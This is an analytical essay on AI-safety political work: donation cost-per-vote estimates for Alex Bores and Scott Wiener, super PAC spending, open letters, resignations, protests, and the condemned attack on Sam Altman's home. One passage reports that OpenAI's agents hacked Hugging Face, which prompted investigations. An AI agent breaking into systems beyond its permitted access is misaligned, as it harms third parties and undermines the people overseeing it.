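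According to the post-mortem, members also began to reason less carefully as the vote approached. A betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about 50% each, and some members took this to mean the race would be so close that even a little help could decide it. But a market can also give two candidates equal odds when one of them will win by a landslide and nobody knows which.

### Neyman's estimate

Kaufman, who had donated to Flynn, concluded that donors should check early whether voters like a candidate, and that having won a local election is a good sign. Bores had already won a seat in the New York legislature. On 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his run for Congress, Neyman published a long appeal for him on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It examined much more closely how much a donation would change his odds of winning.

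The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered. An extra donation decides that election only if Bores would otherwise have lost narrowly, so the calculation doesn't directly use Neyman's estimate that Bores had a 20% chance of winning.

1. **A narrow loss.** Suppose the winner's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. The chance that it is under one point is 1 in 30. In such a race, Neyman gave Bores a two-thirds chance of being in the top two and then an even chance of being the loser. Multiplied together, these make 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A more detailed model gave 1.45%. Neyman expected 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one point, and the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 was about 1.6%.
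2. **The price of a vote.** Neyman guessed that a campaign can usually gain a vote in a primary for $100 of advertising, and tripled this because New York is expensive and the race would be well funded. At $300 a vote, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. That would raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 points, or one point for about $190,000.
3. **Early money.** A large total on the first day impresses unions and politicians who are deciding whom to endorse. Neyman counted first-day money as 2.5 times as valuable as money given in 2026, which cut the price to about $75,000 a point.
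4. **The opposition.** If Bores raised a lot, the AI industry's super PAC might spend more against him. Neyman reduced the value of donations by 10% for this and settled on $85,000 a point.

Neyman then estimated how much a Bores victory would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Wise government decisions, compared with unwise ones, might lower that risk by 5 percentage points. Congress might account for 10% of that, and Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office, such as a cabinet post. So electing him would reduce the risk by 5% × 10% × 2% × 2, or 1 in 5,000.

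Together, the two halves imply that a $7,000 donation on the first day would reduce the risk by about 1 in 6 million. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 1,300 lives on average. Neyman thought Bores was worth funding at $85,000 a point because electing him would do more good than anything else $8.5 million could buy, such as about ten new careers in AI governance.

The price of a vote is the least certain number in the first half. Neyman acknowledged having no good source for it, and gave a 50% chance that the true cost of a percentage point lay between $40,000 and $170,000. Estimates of the extra value of early money came from political operatives, who have a reason to tell donors that their money is urgent, so Neyman used the low end of those estimates.

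The second half is much less certain, because nobody can measure how much one new member improves Congress. In a short EA Forum post in December 2025, Neyman estimated that donations to Bores that month were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities. By that estimate, Bores would still be the better choice if each vote cost four times as much as assumed. But if he would also improve Congress by only 0.2% instead of 2%, the charities would be better.

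People could disagree even about whether electing Bores would help or do harm. One commenter noticed that he had described safety rules as a way to win the AI race, and feared he might resist a ban on frontier AI more firmly than an average Democrat would. For people who think only a ban can prevent catastrophe, electing such a candidate might do no good or even do harm. The estimate is useful partly because they can find the number they disagree with and replace it.

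Federal filings don't record why people gave, so it is unclear how much the post raised. Neyman asked readers to donate through a special link so the campaign would know they cared about AI safety, and several commenters said they had given the maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million around his launch. Erik Bottcher, a rival, had raised $683,000 on his first day, a state record that Neyman had expected Bores to beat.

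In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (April 2026), Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% but lowered his estimate of a donation's value. He estimated that $3,500 would now gain Bores about five votes, down from about 12, and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, down from the roughly 0.04 implied by the October figure. Donations could no longer impress potential endorsers, because the last reporting deadline before the primary had passed. A close result looked likelier, which multiplied the value of a donation by about 1.5, but everyone was spending more than Neyman had expected, which divided it by about 2.5.

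Neyman guessed that volunteers would gain one vote for every five to ten hours they spent phoning strangers or knocking on doors, and might gain one an hour by talking to people they already knew in the district.

### Wiener in California

Two days after the appeal for Bores, Neyman published *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025). Wiener had written SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a weaker bill on transparency and whistleblowers that the governor signed in 2025. He was running for the San Francisco House seat held by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, who hadn't said whether she would retire.

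Neyman rated a first-day donation to Wiener 75% as good as one to Bores. Of those 75 points, 58 came from improving Wiener's chance of winning. Another 6 came from the possibility that a strong fundraising total would encourage Pelosi to retire. The last 11 came from supporting Wiener after he had made powerful enemies over SB 1047, since legislators may avoid such fights if nobody supports them afterwards.

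The main uncertainty was whether Pelosi would retire. Neyman thought this was 60% likely, and gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and 10% if she didn't, or about 31% overall. Neyman warned that the 60% was close to a blind guess, and that changing it could change the recommendation. Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks later.

California puts all candidates into one primary, held on 2 June 2026, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party. A donor's full $7,000 could therefore matter, whereas in New York the second half of that sum could only be spent on a general election that any Democrat would win. But Wiener had raised $1 million before he announced his candidacy, with support from campaigners for housing and LGBT rights, and Neyman expected housing to be Wiener's first priority in Congress. With so many other supporters and issues involved, the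 result of either round would be weak evidence of what AI safety donors can achieve.

### Who spent what in New York

Bores attracted more attention from the AI industry than any other candidate. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, had launched with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent over $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown's defeat had served as a warning to other politicians not to oppose the cryptocurrency industry.

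In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. Its ads criticised his earlier job at the data company Palantir and, according to the EA Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, didn't mention his support for AI safety. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 39% to 35% on 23 June 2026. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main sums of money involved.

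| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Published totals differ because they cover different groups. The first three rows add up to about $19 million, the amount usually given for the safety side. Adding Leading the Future brings the total to the $27 million that Transformer reports for AI super PACs. Neither total includes former mayor Bloomberg's spending, which wasn't about AI. AI safety groups outspent the industry by more than two to one, but with Bloomberg's money included, the two candidates had roughly equal support from outside their campaigns.

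Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic paid for the ads. Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to a network called Public First. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in the second quarter the PAC received $3.3 million from the network's bipartisan super PAC, which got much of its money from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Jobs and Democracy PAC got nearly $10 million more from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic itself had given the nonprofit $20 million, but Transformer has reported that those donations can't be used to influence elections.

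The public doesn't know who paid for most of Jobs and Democracy's ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors.

### Why hard money is worth more

A campaign can spend hard money, the capped donations people give directly to a candidate, on staff, rallies or whichever ads seem to be working. It also gets lower rates than a super PAC for television advertising. A super PAC can't coordinate with the campaign, so it may repeat the candidate's message badly or run an attack that embarrasses supporters, as Protect Our Future did. Neyman guessed that a dollar spent by a super PAC was worth about a quarter as much as a dollar donated early to the campaign, partly because super PAC money does less to show endorsers that a candidate has support.

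The cap on donations to a candidate makes hard money scarce. A billionaire can give $1 million to a super PAC, but Bores needed 286 people giving the $3,500 limit to raise that much for his primary. For this reason, Kaufman decided to make political donations a main form of giving. Large donors face the same cap, and much of the money Anthropic's employees have set aside is in charitable accounts that legally can't fund candidates. Ordinary donors can therefore give candidates money that rich donors can't easily replace.

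By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000, according to Transformer's article on hard money. Employees of AI companies eventually gave Bores over $450,000. That was about a fortieth of what super PACs spent for him, but each dollar probably had much more effect.

It is uncertain how much more effective hard money is than outside spending. After Flynn's defeat, one sceptic pointed out that campaigns also spend much of their money on ads, and would presumably fund any far better uses first. The sceptic guessed that hard money was worth less than twice as much as outside spending. A commenter quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* (2022) said that political scientists generally doubt donations much affect who wins, though they are somewhat more optimistic about lesser-known candidates.

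The New York result also suggests that late super PAC money bought few votes. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, $19 million should have gained Bores about 27,000 votes. He received roughly 35,000 of about 100,000 votes cast, so the ads would have produced most of his support. It is much more likely that each vote cost far more than $700 once both sides were advertising heavily.

### What did the defeat mean?

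The super PAC Leading the Future had wanted to make an example of Bores, and he lost. Neyman wrote before the vote that advisers were already warning members of Congress not to support AI safety in case the super PAC attacked them. The industry could take credit for his defeat even if its ads had changed nothing. On this reading, the defeat hurt AI safety because other politicians might wrongly conclude that the ads had beaten him.

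But Bores's prospects had improved while the industry was attacking him. The prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, and he lost by about four. Lasher was the favourite throughout because the retiring congressman and New York's governor had both endorsed him. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him national news coverage, in which he could talk about AI. On that view, Bores was an underdog who came close and raised the issue, although the attacks can't have been the only help, since his allies were spending millions too.

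Lasher's victory speech points to a third interpretation, which is that voters may dislike technology money whichever side it supports. He promised the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He had also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres. One of Transformer's readers distrusted Bores because of the millions associated with Anthropic, much as Oregon's voters had distrusted Flynn because of cryptocurrency.

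The evidence for that is mixed. Bankman-Fried also spent $1 million to $2 million each on several other candidates in 2022. Their opponents also called them tools of the cryptocurrency industry, but by mid-May several had won their primaries or were likely to. They had more political experience than Flynn, so voters had other ways to judge them. Bores had a record too, which may be why the accusation did him less damage.

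The result didn't discourage donors. A week after the vote, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's super PACs.

### Leicht's warning

More money is coming, because many employees of AI companies will become rich when their companies go public. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that this money could do more harm than good if it all passes through a few organisations. Leicht wants political spending on AI safety to succeed but thinks a small group of funders with similar views makes an easy target, which opponents can use to raise money. When one side endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to defeat that candidate, and both end up paying for expensive ads in the same district. Leicht says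 the fight over Bores led congressional leaders to advise members against taking any position on AI.

Relying on a few organisations also commits the whole movement to their strategy. Leicht's example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have turned the strongest state AI safety laws into federal law but overridden many other state laws on AI. A safety group connected to Public First ran ads against Trahan that attacked the bill for overriding state laws and ignored the safety laws it would have made federal. Leicht, who liked the draft, worries that politicians who care about safety will stop suggesting compromises if safety groups respond this way.

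Leicht wants many separate organisations, each able to persuade a different part of politics, such as security hawks, moderates who like technology or left-wing populists. Leicht also wants donors to say now what they would fund, because a new group needs time to build a reputation. Leicht argues that nobody knows the best strategy yet, in response to the usual objection that a single well-funded organisation could put all its weight behind it. Money can help a politician find a convincing way to talk about AI safety, but any further money mostly goes into election fights where each dollar achieves less.

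The New York figures support the point about diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for Leicht's claim that opponents can cancel out safety spending with a fraction of the money, because Lasher also had Bloomberg's millions and the party establishment behind him. More organisations would not necessarily reduce suspicion either, since the Stanford Review has already portrayed separate groups as one network by tracing their staff and donors. Leicht's plan would work best if the new groups really disagreed, which would require their funders to accept tactics they dislike.

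### How much can one race show?

Bores's defeat is only weak evidence about the accuracy of Neyman's forecast. A loss has a 70% probability if a candidate's chance of winning is 30%, and a 90% probability if that chance is 10%, so it favours the more pessimistic forecast by only 9 to 7. The defeat is even weaker evidence about whether donating was a good decision, since the appeal openly called Bores an underdog and argued that he was worth supporting anyway.

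Bores's race shows that a candidate who campaigns on AI safety can win more than a third of the vote in a Democratic primary despite $8 million in hostile ads. His race and Flynn's also show that huge outside spending isn't enough to win. The result can't show how Bores would have done without the ads on either side, or how many people voted for him because of AI. Votes from Manhattan Democrats are also weak evidence of how voters in a Republican district would respond.

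Politicians may read more into an election result than it justifies. Neyman expected them to react very differently to a one-point win than to a one-point loss, though the two would be almost the same evidence about Leading the Future's power. That gives donors a reason to care about winning particular races, but it also makes it risky to put most of their money into a single famous race.

After Flynn's defeat, Yglesias suggested supporting more candidates in more races, even if each got less super PAC money. Donors would also learn more about the effect of their spending. A super PAC could pick 20 primaries with suitable candidates, spend money on ten chosen at random, and compare the results with forecasts made beforehand. Twenty races would still give only a rough estimate of that effect, but a better one than donors could get from a single defeat.

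## What have open letters, resignations and protests achieved?

The effects of open letters, resignations and marches are hard to judge because the people they address rarely explain why they changed their minds. The clearest successes have come when AI researchers asked their own employers for something easy to grant.

### What AI researchers won before ChatGPT

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed campaigns that AI researchers ran between 2013 and 2019. The best known was at Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department AI programme. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was helping an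 arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

Campaigns aimed at governments achieved less. Eventually, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter about autonomous weapons. Belfield thought such campaigning had put the subject firmly on the international agenda, but countries had not agreed to a ban.

Belfield attributed the successes to the researchers' shared culture and their bargaining power. Skilled people were scarce, so companies couldn't easily replace those who quit, and a company like Google needs a good public image because it depends on the public using its services. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few people in AI belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements often stopped them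 from speaking out even after they left. They also had to keep fighting new projects. A few months after the Maven letter, two Google employees who were opposing a censored search engine for China called this "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Belfield wasn't sure that researchers would keep their bargaining power, since universities were training many more of them. AI itself may now be a bigger threat to that power. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the company's new code. If AI companies come to need fewer people, their employees will have less bargaining power while the danger that worries them is growing.

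### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It had more than 1,800 signatures, including Elon Musk's, within ten days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. But four experts whose work the letter cited expressed concern about it, and AI companies kept developing such systems.

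Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that Musk was the only AI company leader who supported the first letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the second, which didn't call for any restrictions, so they were evidently more willing to warn of extinction than to pause development for six months.

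The effect of these letters is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were alarming governments anyway. The letters at least let campaigners quote the companies' own leaders when someone called the fear of extinction absurd. In October 2025 FLI went back to making a demand, with a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

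### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a letter, with help from the nonprofits Guidelight and Encode, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request was concrete, but their bosses could accept it, and it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

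By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of staff by LinkedIn's rough headcounts. Senior people signed at much higher rates, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

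Mowshowitz thought the organisers had got about as strong a text as they could while still having so many important people sign it. They had done it partly by leaving the nature of the danger vague. Soares objected to that vagueness. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could dramatically improve commutes.

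The signers also disagreed with one another. One OpenAI employee wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while another was against stopping and looked forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences. The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparing for a slowdown rather than for slowing down.

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face only a week before the letter, which could explain part of the letter's success. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said it had forced the company to pause its model training, and later told a podcast that AI developers might have to pace themselves. But the letter's central idea, that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately, was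 older than the hack. Anthropic had argued the same thing in June, in almost the same words. Getting more than a thousand people at rival companies to sign also probably took longer than a week. The hack is more likely to have added signers and drawn outside attention than to have prompted the letter.

### Did Coxon or the hack wake Congress?

On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before he would have received his shares, so he no longer had anything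 to gain from exaggerating the danger to make Anthropic look powerful. People often suspect AI employees of doing this.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. But the House's Republican leaders showed no urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. On 16 September, a bipartisan group asked House leaders in a letter to respond to "these warning shots" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance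 AI guardrails*, 2026). None of the major federal bills had become law by early December.

Some of this began before Coxon resigned. In July, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Senator John Thune, the majority leader, said that month he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". On 3 September, the sponsors of the strongest state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

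Much of what officials did after the resignation was also about the hack. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI the next day asking for details. An observer quoted by thezvi said every senator at the later hearing on rogue AI agents seemed to know about the hack. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about Hugging Face.

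The best evidence for Coxon's influence is that different people spoke up. Reuters reporter Rozen found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company employees and included lawmakers who seldom join arguments about AI. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The House was in recess when lawmakers reacted, so the summer break can't explain why most members had said so little in the seven weeks since the hack.

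Campaigners noticed the change in meetings. In a conversation he published, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and volunteers for PauseAI US, recalled a call a few weeks before the resignation in which congressional staff ruled out a treaty. They seemed so unfamiliar with Hugging Face that they joked about "face huggers". After the resignation, staff were asking how much money the US AI Safety Institute should get. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, said in the same conversation that she brought constituents to Congress about four days after Coxon's posts. She compared the moment to water finally boiling after absorbing heat for a long time.

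The comparison fits the evidence fairly well. The hack gave officials something definite to investigate, and Coxon gave many of them a reason to pay attention to it. A resignation without a hack would probably have done much less, since earlier ones had. That makes the effect hard to repeat, because a campaign can persuade another employee to resign but can't arrange for the public to be frightened beforehand. At least one other resignation did follow, when Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

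The excitement spread to the forums too. In a post titled "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI's international organisation, urged readers to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, protesting and speaking out. The post was pure rallying, but Fournes had a reason for the hurry. Politicians' attention might not last, and a forum that allowed only careful evaluation might have finished too late.

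### Two hundred people in San Francisco

The marches have been much smaller. On 21 March 2026 Stop the AI Race, a group organised by Michaël Trazzi, marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its event page lists 189 attendees. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens", and Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white.

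The marchers wanted each company's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab did the same. In January, four months after a protest outside Google DeepMind had asked for a conditional pause, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would be open to one. The protesters may have helped put the question to him, but there's no evidence that they changed his answer. Trazzi pointed out before the July march that a chief executive who expects to slow down hasn't committed to anything.

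About 200 people from 13 groups were due to march again on 11 July. Trazzi advertised the march on the EA Forum, quoting Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came "from our conspiracy" and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. After Altman and Amodei began calling for government help to control the pace of AI, Trazzi organised another march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and halt frontier development in the city.

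PauseAI's British branch achieved a more tangible result in August 2025, when its members emailed their MPs and 60 parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. The branch costs about £100,000 a year to run, and one of its members estimated that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a movement that started with 200 marchers would take a little over five years to reach the 100,000 that MIRI wants in Washington, which is too slow for people who expect the decisive AI systems before 2030.

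### Should the movement look outward?

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI supports its case for growing with the example of a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its arguments but said that acting on them was impossible without public support. More papers and briefings wouldn't have helped, because this politician was already convinced. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers. These figures measure effort more than results, but they suggest that volunteers can get lawmakers to meet them.

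*The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field's leaders long excluded the public deliberately, for fear that attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. That fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger helped to inspire OpenAI's founding. But the article argues that their secrecy left room for industry lobbyists, populists and violent individuals, and made the field look closed to outsiders. "Being too insular" was among the main complaints in a survey two years earlier that asked 17 AI safety experts about the community's mistakes. The article recommends that campaigners start with what people already worry about, such as jobs and surveillance, even if this means giving up some control over the message.

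A broader message can also put people off. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), Sloan, who isn't part of the AI safety community, wrote that the July march's single, carefully worded demand attracted him. He wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general. Someone whose neighbourhood is getting a data centre might prefer the broader march. The July organisers attracted both sorts of people by keeping the demand narrow while inviting groups that had other reasons to march. Attracting both becomes harder if the march succeeds, because a company's promise to pause if its rivals did would satisfy Sloan but do nothing about the data centre.

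### What research on protest shows

Protests of a few hundred people are too small to have a measurable effect on AI policy, so researchers have to study bigger movements. Large protests tend to happen where people already support the cause, which makes the effect of the protests hard to isolate. *Do Protests Work?* (2025), a review Michael Dickens wrote for effective altruists, concentrates on natural experiments that avoid this problem. Several compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry, because rain keeps protesters at home for reasons unrelated to politics. If the movement later does better in the dry places, its protests probably helped.

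Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, more people came, the local movement was stronger afterwards, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. They estimated that each extra protester produced well over one extra vote. Dickens was about 90% confident that protests work in some settings, but unsure how far that applies to other settings.

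In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. These protests got newspapers and members of Congress talking about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters used violence, attention moved to crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate how violent protests affected that November's election. The violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to make Richard Nixon president.

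That range is wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Rain also falls on many neighbouring counties at once, so there are fewer independent cases than counties. Applying the results to AI adds more doubt. The peaceful civil rights marchers won sympathy partly by suffering violence for rights that other Americans already had, while the San Francisco marchers were warning of something that hasn't happened yet. The studies also measured votes, but a campaign for a treaty needs governments to agree as well.

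Experiments give clearer evidence on how protest tactics affect public support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had people consider either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, for various causes, including animal rights. In all six experiments the extreme actions reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its cause. People mostly reacted this way whatever their earlier views on the issue. The experiments recorded only immediate reactions, so the effect might fade, and they can't show whether disruption puts useful pressure on a company. They still give AI campaigners good reason to expect that blocking an office would attract more attention but reduce their public support.

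### The attack on Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. That morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and KRDO reported that he was in custody without bail. He had not been tried at the time of these reports. Within two days police also arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, but released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

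Moreno-Gama had written online about extinction from AI and had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages there, had no role in the group and never attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many peaceful campaigners write similar sentences, so moderators can't identify a dangerous person from such words alone. In an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he had spoken more plainly of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive.

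PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but others stopped this when they realised that investigators might need them. FLI's president also condemned the violence. The previous November, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man associated with Stop AI, a separate protest group. When Stop AI's members found his home unlocked and empty, they warned the security teams of the major AI companies and published an appeal to him to get in touch. A forum or campaign that discusses human extinction needs to decide in advance who will answer an ambiguous message, when to warn a possible target and which records to keep.

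Someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone may think that hurting a few people to prevent it is the lesser evil, and these groups have to answer that argument. *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls such violence unforgivable and compares the reasoning to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves many.

But in the trolley problem, we know that the lever works. Killing or frightening one executive wouldn't stop that executive's company, let alone its competitors, and Wasow's results suggest that it would turn the public against the cause. A treaty needs the trust of governments, which won't want to appear to give in to attackers. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure most diseases could also use the same argument to justify attacking people who want a pause. If a strong enough belief about the future justified violence, it would do so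 even for people whose beliefs are wrong.

In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI says that violence defeats the group's objectives and, more importantly, is morally wrong. Its staff and volunteers want to protect everyone, including Altman, from AI.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. But researchers who believe AI could kill everyone can't keep quiet just because one listener might turn violent, any more than climate scientists can. PauseAI argued that the real danger is frightened people acting alone, with nobody to restrain them or offer them something peaceful to do. That is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case doesn't support it much, since he had access to such a group for two years and hardly took part. Reactions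 to the attack also complicate the argument for a broader movement. People in AI safety quickly condemned it, while strangers on Instagram and Reddit made jokes and offered to pay his bail, so a campaign needs to state its rules more clearly as it recruits more outsiders.

### Naming and shaming

In 2026 PauseAI's leaders extended their commitment to nonviolence to cover insults. PauseAI's international organisation, which Fournes runs and whose board Meindertsma chairs, announced in a letter that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, meaning Elmore. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation, despite its name.) PauseAI wrote that members should point out harmful actions but never attack anyone's character, and that campaigners won't win by vilifying people they are "trying to bring to the table".

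Elmore criticises people at AI companies by name, including safety researchers. When Shapira asks about a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore replies that nobody can be serious about safety and work there. Elmore has argued that the emergency is too severe for politeness, that people easily ignore polite criticism, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. Callouts also bring in donations and volunteers. Since these researchers often come from the same communities as the protesters, their friends' disapproval may matter to them more than a stranger's.

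Many LessWrong members who commented on the letter disliked Elmore's methods but thought PauseAI's principle was wrong. People need to be able to discuss whether the head of an AI company is trustworthy, and past actions are some of the best evidence. One commenter found it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties with PauseAI US and would probably change the organisation's name, but he didn't endorse every reason in the letter. Another commenter suggested that organisations should stick to facts they can check, such as a company dropping a promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals, since an organisation can't know that all its members share a judgement.

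The harshest dispute was over Elmore's call for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees. One commenter thought this went beyond criticism and would end cooperation with safety researchers whose papers campaigners could show to politicians. Habryka replied that a trial is the alternative to violence, and that he wanted courts to decide whether building such dangerous systems was already reckless endangerment under existing law. Others answered that the original Nuremberg court had punished people under laws written after the fact and hanged some of them. They also thought it unwise to tell opponents they would gain nothing by changing sides.

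Elmore's defenders said that Elmore makes moderate demands look reasonable by going further than others. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect, and there is some evidence for it. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands didn't have this effect. A British survey questioned 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

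Neither study tested personal insults, which may affect people differently from roadblocks. Drivers stuck in traffic get annoyed with the protesters, but being called evil may turn someone into an enemy for life. In the LessWrong discussion, one person who works on AI safety complained that Elmore had compared them to a defender of slavery over a tweet meant as a joke.

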